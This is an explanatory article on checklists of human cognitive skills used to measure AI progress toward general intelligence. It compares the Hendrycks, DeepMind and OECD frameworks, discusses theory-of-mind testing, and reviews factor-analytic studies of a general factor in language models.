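# Checklists of cognitive skills as a measure of progress toward general AI

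## What a capability checklist is

A capability checklist is a list of human mental skills, with a mark beside each to show whether an AI system has it too. Researchers use such lists to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive skills. Definitions differ on how close the match must be and to which people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a standard based more on jobs than on cognitive skills. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine definitions for Google DeepMind. They noted that even a simple definition, a machine that can do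 the cognitive tasks people typically do, leaves open which tasks and which people, both of which a checklist specifies.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many kinds of skill a system has, and depth is how well it performs each one. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. By contrast, the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, could attempt almost anything but were barely articulate.

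Morris and colleagues arranged the two quantities in a grid. Depth runs from "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) and "Expert" (the 90th) to two higher levels. From "Competent" up, a system is compared only with adults who have the skill, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate writers. To be rated at a level as a general system, an AI has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the group judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and most other tasks, and so Emerging overall.

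This grid has only two values for breadth, "narrow" and "general." *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Their objection also applies to checklists, since a system that passes six out of ten items is neither narrow nor general.

The two quantities also explain an early dispute. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could discuss so many topics and attempt so many tasks. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth was crucial, but replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet perform well enough to count as AGI.

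### Skills, tasks, tests and constructs

A skill is a general ability, such as reasoning through a calculation in several steps. A task is one piece of work that requires the skill, and a test is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The construct is the ability the tester wants to measure, as distinct from the score.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare language models. One of its examples, GSM8K, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, which is its construct. It uses grade-school word problems and counts answers that match the key exactly. A model that had memorized the key would get full marks even if it could not reason at all. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct, and only 53% of the articles it reviewed offered any argument for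 it.

Fewer still, 32%, included a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. A checklist is meant to show whether machines match people, so anyone who wants to use the other two thirds to score one must first test people.

### The five parts of an entry

A complete entry on a checklist has an item, a test, a pass mark, a weight and a date. The item might be, for example, working out what another person believes.

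An item is a skill, ability or task on which a system gets a mark. One example is what psychologists call theory of mind, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to other people and to understand that these may differ from one's own.

In one sample question for a theory-of-mind test, Mary picks up a can of moldy Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Is she likely to know about the mold? A reader who answers from their own knowledge instead of Mary's gets it wrong. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) adopts this separation between the reader's knowledge and the character's as a requirement for any theory-of-mind task, calls it "non-merging," and notes that many tests of language models lack it. Results also depend on the test conditions, including the harness, which is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes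 and gives it tools. A model with a search engine in its harness can pass a test of historical memory by looking up the answers.

The pass mark is the level of performance at which an item counts as achieved, and the choice of pass mark can greatly change the result. To avoid contamination, which is exposure of a model in training to test questions or close copies of them, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new theory-of-mind tasks by hand. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved about as many as six-year-old children do. GPT-4 therefore passes if the pass mark is a six-year-old's performance. Hendrycks and colleagues, who hold systems to the standard of a well-educated adult, gave it zero. They also used different questions, so the pass mark may not explain the whole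 gap. A perfect score would not be a fair pass mark either, because adults make mistakes too. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which adults who knew where an object was overestimated the chance that a misinformed character would look there.

An item's weight is its share of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind 2 points out of 100, and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, earned both. The aggregate score is the sum of the points earned on all items, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. A cognitive profile instead reports the score for each ability separately. GPT-5's profile was jagged, meaning that it combined great strengths and great weaknesses in a way that is unusual in people. It earned all 10 points for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which is relevant to continual learning,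 or acquiring lasting knowledge and skills from experience after deployment.

The date records when a system received its mark. Some entries also include a forecast of when a system will pass, given as a future date or a probability. An item with a forecast is a milestone.

An entry can have all five parts and still mislead if the score does not reflect the construct it is meant to measure. In one classic version of the false-belief task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent and the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original task, often still answered that the character believed the bag held chocolate. Its earlier passes had evidently depended partly on the story's familiar form.

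Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied the internal workings of a model that answers such questions correctly. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and traced the answer to two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between words. One group detects that a representation no longer matches the world, and the other, later in the network, retrieves the answer. This kind of mismatch isn't limited to beliefs, since an out-of-date photograph also fails to match the world. The researchers leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

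Researchers disagree about whether the model should lose its mark for this. Morris and colleagues hold that AGI concerns capabilities, not processes, and on that view a system that reliably works out what Mary knows has the skill, however it gets there. Ullman's result counts against the model on any view, because the answers were wrong. Knowing the mechanism still helps testers choose variations that might break the performance.

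### How a list differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is one test, usually of one construct, while a single item on a checklist may draw on several benchmarks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing every ability in several formats, because the quirks of any one format can raise or lower the score.

Checklist items also stay useful for longer than benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them, and it then needs to be replaced even if the skill it tests is still of interest. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore describe their list as neither a dataset nor an automatic evaluation. Anyone can check the items by hand and add the best tests available at the time.

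The drawback is that somebody has to decide what goes on the list. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not AGI, but passing all five would not show that it is, because the list leaves out too much.

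### Two early lists

Turing (1950) is best known for the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking typed questions. The paper also lists things that skeptics said no machine would ever do. Some are character traits, such as kindness, friendliness, initiative and a sense of humor. Others include falling in love, telling right from wrong and enjoying strawberries and cream. Several would fit on a checklist today, including learning from experience, using words properly, thinking about oneself and doing something really new.

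Turing thought that most of these claims rested on a careless induction. People had seen thousands of machines, each ugly and good for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines must be like that. He then took some of the items in turn:

- **Making mistakes.** A machine free of mechanical faults can still reach a false conclusion, for instance when it generalizes from experience.
- **Thinking about itself.** A machine could help to write its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure. Turing expected this in the near future.
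- **Varied behavior.** The complaint amounted to saying that machines had little storage. Until shortly before, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare.
- **Novelty.** Machines often surprised him, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of facts at once.

He allowed that a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries, but thought the attempt would be idiotic. He also predicted that skeptics who were told how a machine does one of these things would find the method "rather base." The argument over attention heads and beliefs is somewhat similar.

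Turing's list has no tests or pass marks for its items, so a dispute over whether a machine is kind, for example, could never be settled. He did have one test for everything, the imitation game, but Morris and colleagues observe that modern language models pass some versions of it and that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

Allen Newell, a founder of both AI and cognitive science, drew up a list for another purpose. He complained that psychologists focused on specific issues and neglected the mind as a whole. In 1980, and again in 1990, he set out thirteen criteria that a theory of the whole mind should satisfy. In 2003, John Anderson and Christian Lebiere condensed them to twelve, suggested how to grade each one, and applied this "Newell Test" to two theories, classical connectionism and ACT-R. Classical connectionism explains thought by networks of simple units that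 learn by adjusting their connections. ACT-R, which Anderson had created, combines explicit facts and rules with numerical quantities that determine which of them the mind uses.

| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behavior | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behavior | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge base | Worse | Mixed |
| Coping with a changing world | Mixed | Better |
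| Combining knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
| Development | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Realization in the brain | Best | Worse |

Anderson and Lebiere graded each theory's results only against that theory's other results. They had first planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone. Reviewers persuaded them to include a second theory, but they felt it made no sense to grade their own work competitively against somebody else's. They instead ranked each theory's results under a fixed quota of one Best, four Better, two Mixed, four Worse and one Worst. The table therefore shows that language is a relative strength of one theory and a relative weakness of the other, but not which theory handles language better. Column totals can't be used to compare the theories either, because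 the quota makes them equal.

The Newell Test was meant to show each theory's supporters where to work next. Anderson and Lebiere reported that an earlier push to connect ACT-R to perception and action had forced them to redesign its core, and they expected the brain criterion to force another redesign. They also admitted that they had no satisfactory measure for development and evolution and had relied largely on judgment. A published reply, *Poppering the Newell Test* (2003), objected that the list focused on the areas a theory should cover and did too little to exclude false predictions. AI checklists face the same risk when an item rewards a few successes and nobody looks for cases where the system fails.

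Newell's last three criteria concern how a mind comes about and what it is made of. A list that follows the rule of assessing capabilities rather than processes excludes them. His criteria of learning, language and broad knowledge, however, reappear on the AI checklists of the 2020s.

### Why people keep such lists

The most practical reason to use a checklist is to find gaps. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one of the ten broad abilities they list will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. With a separate mark for each ability, developers can see which one to work on.

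Policy makers care instead about what a system may soon be able to do to other people. Morris and colleagues want each level of their grid to list the risks it introduces, and point out that the order in which systems gain skills can matter. A system that became expert in chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous. An aggregate score would hide that order, so they recommend that developers publish each model's mix of levels.

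Checklists also seem to offer a way to settle claims that AGI has arrived, such as OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that it might have come with the Astra model. Musser observes that by some older definitions AGI came years ago, and that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. A checklist can settle the matter only for people who accepted its items and pass marks beforehand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes rules for judging such claims, rates the DeepMind levels highly for treating generality as an explicit axis, but finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Those decisions stay with DeepMind, which also builds AI systems that would be graded by the levels.

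## Where the items come from

Three current checklists draw their items from different sources. Hendrycks and colleagues used a theory about how people's test scores vary together. Burnell and colleagues used findings from psychology and neuroscience. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, had experts write scales for nine abilities and published them in June 2025 as its AI Capability Indicators. These sources explain much of what each list includes and omits.

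### Grouping test scores

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It sorts human mental abilities into three levels, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and about 80 narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom.

The grouping starts with a table of scores from many people on many tests. The psychologist Patrick Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics capabilities* (2021), traces the method to Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do better than average on others. Spearman explained this by a general factor, a hidden quantity that contributes to every score. In the simplest version of the model, a person's score on a test equals their general ability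 multiplied by the test's "loading," plus a part specific to that test. The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the general factor.

If two tests share only the general factor, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. For example, scores on a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a reading test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If they actually correlate at 0.75, the tests must have something else in common, so the analyst adds a second factor, perhaps verbal ability. Analysts use factor analysis to do this for the whole table at once, finding a small set of factors that reproduces all the correlations reasonably well. The factors usually correlate with each other too, so the analyst can group them in turn, which produces the levels of the map.

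In 1938 Louis Thurstone gave a wide range of tests to college students and identified seven abilities, including word fluency, number facility and perceptual speed. Horn and Cattell later distinguished fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ability, which rests on acquired knowledge and peaks later in life. Carroll reanalyzed 460 datasets from almost a century of research and in 1993 published a model with eight broad abilities below a general factor. The studies used different tests, so he had to decide when two factors were the same ability. Kyllonen notes that these decisions were informed but subjective.

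The merger of Carroll's theory with Horn and Cattell's began partly by luck. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* traces it to Carroll's and Horn's consultations with the developers of the Woodcock-Johnson, a commercial intelligence test. Kevin McGrew, who proposed the merged theory with Richard Woodcock in 2001, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and point out that almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow it. They also drew on its large stock of tests that each isolate one narrow ability, so that a strength in one area can't mask a weakness in another. For example, they test adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test taker works out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong."

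The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use are a selection from the broad abilities in CHC theory. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* counts 17 of these, and *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* reports that three of the 17 are unconfirmed, while leading experts would accept perhaps 20. The theory also keeps changing. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* explains that researchers split long-term retrieval into two broad abilities when evidence suggested that learning efficiently and retrieving fluently were distinct. Hendrycks and colleagues also list storing memories and retrieving them separately.

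Critics of CHC say that it includes too many abilities with too little justification and plays down the general factor. A rival model, which places verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities below the general factor, fits some data slightly better. But Johnson, who helped develop the rival model, doubts that either has found the mind's natural divisions, because "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it." It cannot produce a factor for an ability that no test measures.

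Another criticism is that CHC theorists combined recalling facts with producing ideas, which Kyllonen considers disparate functions. The same criticism applies to Hendrycks and colleagues' entry for memory retrieval, which tests both whether a system can list many uses for a pencil and whether it notices that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa. They score the two parts separately, though, and GPT-5 earned most of the credit for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts.

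### Faculties from the laboratory

Burnell and colleagues started from the mental processes that let people cope with a complex and changing world. Their evidence includes laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models of thought and studies of patients with brain damage.

Studies of patients can distinguish abilities that healthy people's test scores might not. A 1980 paper by Neal Cohen and Larry Squire, which DeepMind cites, reported that people with amnesia could still learn and retain a pattern-analyzing skill. Knowing how to do something must therefore be at least partly separate from knowing that something is true, and the DeepMind list has an entry for each.

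The list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Generation means producing outputs such as speech, text, movements or mouse clicks. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, including a sense of how likely one is to be right. Executive functions, such as planning and suppressing habits, help one pursue goals. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once.

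Each faculty has subdivisions. Memory includes prospective memory, such as remembering to buy milk when you reach the store, and forgetting, because a memory full of outdated information is harder to search. Burnell and colleagues separate learning from memory by how each fails. A system that recalls old facts but can't update them has a learning problem, and one that learns a fact and later loses it has a memory problem.

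Other boundaries are less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues count working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it, as one of their ten abilities, while Burnell and colleagues treat it as one part of executive functions. Burnell and colleagues list selective attention under attention, but note that many researchers count it as an executive function. A different team could have used the same literature to make a list of eight or twelve items.

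Good tests are also scarce for much of the list. When Burnell and colleagues announced the list, they offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests, focusing on the five faculties where good tests were most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Scales from expert panels

The OECD first hoped to adopt a single list from psychology. Stuart Elliott, in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities* (2021), describes how a workshop in October 2020 changed the plan. Computer scientists there argued that human tests sample a few abilities and that examiners assume the rest. An examiner can assume that an adult who passes a reading test also has common sense, but can't assume this of a machine. Elliott also lists learning from a single example and knowledge of one's own experiences among the abilities that tests for people often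 omit.

The OECD based its scales on human abilities rather than work tasks. A modern economy has thousands of tasks, and most require several abilities at once, so failure at a task doesn't show which ability is missing. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked on the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The experts used tests where they existed and their own judgment elsewhere.

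Three of the nine scales concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Manipulation is the handling of objects. Robotic intelligence is the ability to combine perception, movement and thought to act independently in the world. The other six scales cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition together with critical thinking, and knowledge together with learning and memory. The experts gave sample tasks for each level:

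| Level | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move cereal boxes from fixed positions into cases | Vacuum a floor | Replace an ingredient in a recipe |
| 2 | Put toy blocks from a table into a container | Pick fruit | Paint a current head of state in the style of the Dutch masters |
| 3 | Set a table | Carry supplies and clean in a hospital | Win a video game with an unexpected strategy |
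| 4 | Unload a dishwasher | Cook with whatever ingredients are available | Write a funny, personal wedding speech |
| 5 | Help a person dress | Assist a person with disabilities at home | Write an acclaimed autobiographical bestseller |

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the state of the art in November 2024, so it is of little use for judging the systems of late 2026. It puts four abilities at level 3 (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and the other five at level 2. Industrial robot arms, for example, handled objects well in controlled factories but had trouble with clutter and with fragile or irregular objects.

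The experts put steps that AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and steps still to come at the top. The OECD says this is why every rating came out at 2 or 3, so a rating of 2 does not mean that AI is two-fifths of the way to human performance. Each rating also describes the best system of any kind in that area. Creativity is at level 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google, while language models typically reach level 2. The OECD suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for AGI, but this makes sense only if a single system has to meet it. Otherwise, nine different machines could meet it by each reaching level 5 on one scale.

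Separate teams wrote the scales, which are not always consistent. On the knowledge scale, AI overcomes language models' tendency to invent facts at level 5, but critical evaluation of one's own knowledge already appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD admits that it may need to harmonize the scales. The rule for reaching a level also varies, with one chapter requiring "most aspects" of the description and another "all aspects."

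### What each list leaves out

The three lists place the disputed abilities as follows:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | CHC theory | Psychology and neuroscience | Expert panels |
| Structure | Ten broad abilities | Eight basic and two composite faculties | Nine scales of five levels |
| Speed | Own entry | No entry, but measured throughout | No scale |
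| Bodily skill | Left out | Part of generation | Two scales |
| Attention | Part of other entries | Own entry | No scale |
| Metacognition | No entry | Own entry | Own scale, with critical thinking |
| Social skill | Spread over three entries | Own entry | Own scale |
| Creativity | Idea-fluency tests only | No entry, but parts covered | Own scale |

**Speed.** Hendrycks and colleagues test ten kinds of speed, including how many circles a system can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters, since a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time. But speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, so they measure it alongside every faculty instead of counting it as one. Kyllonen had doubted that human speed tests would be useful for machines, because they are mostly easy, timed versions of other tests. The case against a separate entry is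 fairly strong, since a company could raise its model's score by running the same model on faster chips.

**Bodily skill.** Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. The OECD includes them because it wants to know which human work AI can do, and much of that work is physical. The OECD (2026) used the scales to estimate how exposed different occupations are to AI, and found some most exposed to language systems and others to robotics and machine vision. Its description of manipulation also shows that mind and body are hard to separate, because a robot needs perception and planning to adjust its grip. Burnell and colleagues include motor control, but count only how well a system carries out a movement and assign the choice of movement to other faculties.

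The lists probably differ on attention because of the methods behind them. Kyllonen reports that people's scores for attention, working memory, executive function and fluid ability overlap strongly, so researchers who group scores have little reason to separate these abilities. Experimenters can study them separately, for example by adding distractions to a task, and Burnell and colleagues follow that approach.

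The item closest to metacognition on Hendrycks and colleagues' list is the test for invented facts. It covers one result of poor self-knowledge, but not, for example, whether a system can tell that it lacks a document it needs. The OECD includes that example at level 4, where an assistant doing paperwork has to work out whether it has all the attachments.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that their list already covers social skill, with empathy under common sense, facial expressions under image captioning and theory of mind under reasoning. Studies of people, however, support a separate entry. Kyllonen cites a 2014 study by MacCann and colleagues, which gave people both emotional and CHC-type tests and found a distinct factor for emotional intelligence. He also recommends an entry for collaboration, because a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues found that some teams did better than others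 across many tasks, regardless of their members' individual ability. Burnell and colleagues include cooperation and negotiation, and also persuasion and deception, which they acknowledge could be harmful. The OECD's standard is much more physical, and it marked down GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly for having no body.

Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off their list because judgments of quality are subjective, especially when a work is new, and because novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behavior in general. They do list mental flexibility, knowledge and problem solving, which all contribute to creativity. The OECD accepts that researchers have defined human creativity in a hundred or more ways, but includes it because it wants evidence on a skill that many people assume machines can't have. Its scale starts with useful imitation, then adds novelty and then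 surprise. The top level requires a system to have its own goals, which has more to do with autonomy than with skill.

### Abilities that only machines have

A list modeled on people can leave out abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues mention two, sensing with lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and generating images directly, but leave them for future versions. They do include one ability with no exact human equivalent, the direct perception of text. People read with their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives text already divided into units called tokens, so it doesn't have to recognize letters. Receiving text this way also contributes to its spelling mistakes. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

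The OECD distinguishes quantitatively superhuman systems, which do human tasks faster or more accurately than people, from qualitatively superhuman systems, which do things no person can do. The current scales can cover the first kind, and the OECD may later extend them to cover the second.

Hendrycks and colleagues include a machine ability in their list without labeling it as one. To earn full marks for visual processing, a system has to generate pictures and short videos, such as one of somebody typing on a keyboard. Most well-educated adults could make such a video only by filming it. The item does not follow from a definition based on what such adults can do, though it may still be useful.

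Leaving out abilities that people lack does no harm if the question is only whether a system matches people. The omission matters much more to a government that wants to know what a system could do, because an ability missing from every list of human skills might make the system dangerous.

The opposite mistake is to require something that machines don't need. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems, and note that a system may behave intelligently without every human sense. But it is hard to know in advance which items to drop. In 2021 Kyllonen suggested excluding memory from AI tests, partly because technology had reduced the need to memorize arbitrary lists. Four years later Hendrycks and colleagues named long-term memory storage as perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI. Kyllonen was thinking mainly of laboratory tasks with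 strings of words and symbols, while the later item covers things such as remembering last week's conversation. Still, a list maker who followed Kyllonen's advice could easily have left out both.

A checklist can also combine human and machine sources from the start. José Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* (2021), reviewed classifications from both fields and proposed 14 abilities for describing AI systems. Whether human categories fit machines at all is a separate question that depends on how machines' own scores vary.

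### Choosing the reference person

Hendrycks and colleagues say they compare AI with one well-educated adult, not with the combined knowledge of all such adults. But their sample questions cover calculus, the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, Iran's Guardian Council and the poses of ancient Greek statues, and few graduates could answer them all. The authors acknowledge that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, and that a college degree would not be enough. They also acknowledge that their examples depend on English and on a particular culture.

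Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier frameworks lack robust comparisons with human performance. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school (equivalent to an American high-school diploma). They want the sample to be broad but limited to adults who have developed the knowledge that everyday situations require. A system's result on each faculty is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.

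Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. Few people would meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. But Spearman found that they are related, and if every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, the figure would be one in eleven. Burnell and colleagues also describe a much stronger result, the 99th percentile on every faculty, but say that even this would need further scrutiny because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

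The OECD's scales compare AI with different kinds of people. Level 5 means ordinary human sight for vision, a skilled person for manipulation and a world-class creator for creativity. For social interaction, it includes "unlimited" social memory, which nobody has. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and plans either to use the same kind of person on every scale or to vary the comparison on purpose. For now, level 5 on every scale is an odd benchmark for human-level intelligence, because no human would reach it.

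Elliott reports a more basic doubt from the psychologist Arthur Graesser, who asked whether people should be the standard at all or whether testers should use an objective ideal. The ideal in arithmetic is the right answer, but it is hard to define for a wedding speech, where comparison with people may be the only practical choice.

### Whether the lists are complete

None of the three teams claims that its list covers the whole mind. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their conception of intelligence is "not exhaustive," that their knowledge questions are selective, and that other collections of tasks would be reasonable. Yet they define a score of 100% as AGI, so a system could meet their definition while lacking an ability that the list omits, such as negotiation.

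Burnell and colleagues are more cautious, calling their list a starting point and its completeness a hypothesis. They have theoretical reasons to expect that a system that can't plan will fail at long tasks and that one with poor social understanding will struggle in complex dealings with people, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links.

The OECD aimed to cover "all critical aspects" of AI capabilities, but it released the scales as a beta version and listed adding more abilities among its next steps. Its experts had already drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD published in a technical report but left out of the beta.

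## Whether human ability categories fit machines

Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a few short tests can stand in for many skills that nobody tests directly. A checklist that takes its items from human psychology relies on the same correlation, which may not hold for machines. Researchers have investigated this by treating each AI model like a person taking a set of tests.

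### Factor analysis with five made-up models

Suppose that five models take four tests and get these percentage scores:

| Model | Algebra | Physics | History | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 21 | 36 | 34 |
| B | 48 | 52 | 26 | 34 |
| C | 46 | 54 | 56 | 44 |
| D | 48 | 52 | 66 | 74 |
| E | 79 | 71 | 66 | 64 |

The analyst first correlates every pair of tests. Algebra and physics correlate at 0.91, and history and law at 0.89. Algebra and physics each correlate at 0.57 with both history and law. All six correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

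Two hidden quantities, a model's average score and its relative strength in science or the humanities, can nearly reproduce these correlations. The average rises from 30 for model A to 70 for model E. Model B averages 40 and scores about 10 points above that in science and 10 below it in history and law, so the two quantities predict scores of 50, 50, 30 and 30. Its actual scores are 48, 52, 26 and 34.

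In a principal component analysis, a simple method related to factor analysis, the first component accounts for 76% of the variance (the differences between models across all the tests) and the second for 19%. Unlike this method, factor analysis separates out the part of each score that is specific to one test, such as the effect of an unusual answer format.

This arithmetic does not determine what the quantities are. An analyst might call the first one "general ability," but it could be anything that raises all four scores.

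### The general factor in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran an early factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Ryan Burnell later led the work on DeepMind's checklist. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-copies, and found one dominant factor among the remaining 591. Their 12 tests were meant to cover four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge.

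Across models, every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. One likely reason for the higher figures is that the tests were very reliable, because models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which averages out luck. But even the six shortest tests, with about 50 questions or fewer, correlated at 0.63, still above the human range. Another reason may be that the tests were fairly similar, since none measured spatial ability.

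Ilić and Gignac did not find the four CHC abilities. A model with all four produced negative variances, which are impossible. Besides the general factor, they found only one group factor, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. One of their reasoning tests, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description. It correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, which were mathematical. These results are weak evidence against the CHC categories, because the test writers were not trying to measure CHC abilities and HellaSwag could reasonably count as a reading test.

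Three newer studies, all from 2026, also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns, used 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of puzzle, from spotting sarcasm to evaluating logical formulas. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* had complete results for only 19 models, on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

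| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Kearns's figure is not quite comparable with the others, because it leaves out the variance that belongs to single tests.

### Bigger training runs raise every score

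Larger training runs tend to raise all of a model's scores at once. Suppose the five made-up models double in size at each step from A to E. Size would then explain their average scores completely, and "general ability" would be another name for size. If the analyst subtracts the part of each score that size predicts, the correlation between algebra and history changes from 0.57 to −0.80, because only each model's leaning toward science or the humanities remains. Psychologists would have a similar problem if they tested toddlers and adults together, since vocabulary would correlate with shoe size because both increase with age.

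Real models show some of this effect. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training. When Kearns subtracted the effect of parameter count from the puzzle scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer subtracted the trend over time instead, since later models are usually better at everything, and the largest factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

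Size and release date therefore explain part of the general factor, but apparently not most of it. Both are rough measures of training, since parameter count ignores how much text a model trained on, and two models released on the same day may have had very different budgets. A better measure might explain more of the factor. Krakauer also points out that models train on overlapping internet text and that companies optimize for well-known benchmarks, either of which could produce correlations without any shared skill.

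Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. When he included size in his statistical model, he found two factors of similar strength instead, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But he had also rescaled the scores, stretching differences near the guessing rate and near 100%. Rescaling without the size term gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The single dominant factor seems to have depended at least partly on the scale of the scores, so finding two factors is not good evidence for his explanation.

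A related problem is that many public models are modified versions of the same base model. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) controlled for the base model in results from more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. They found a chain of three capabilities in which general problem solving contributes to following instructions, which contributes to mathematical reasoning.

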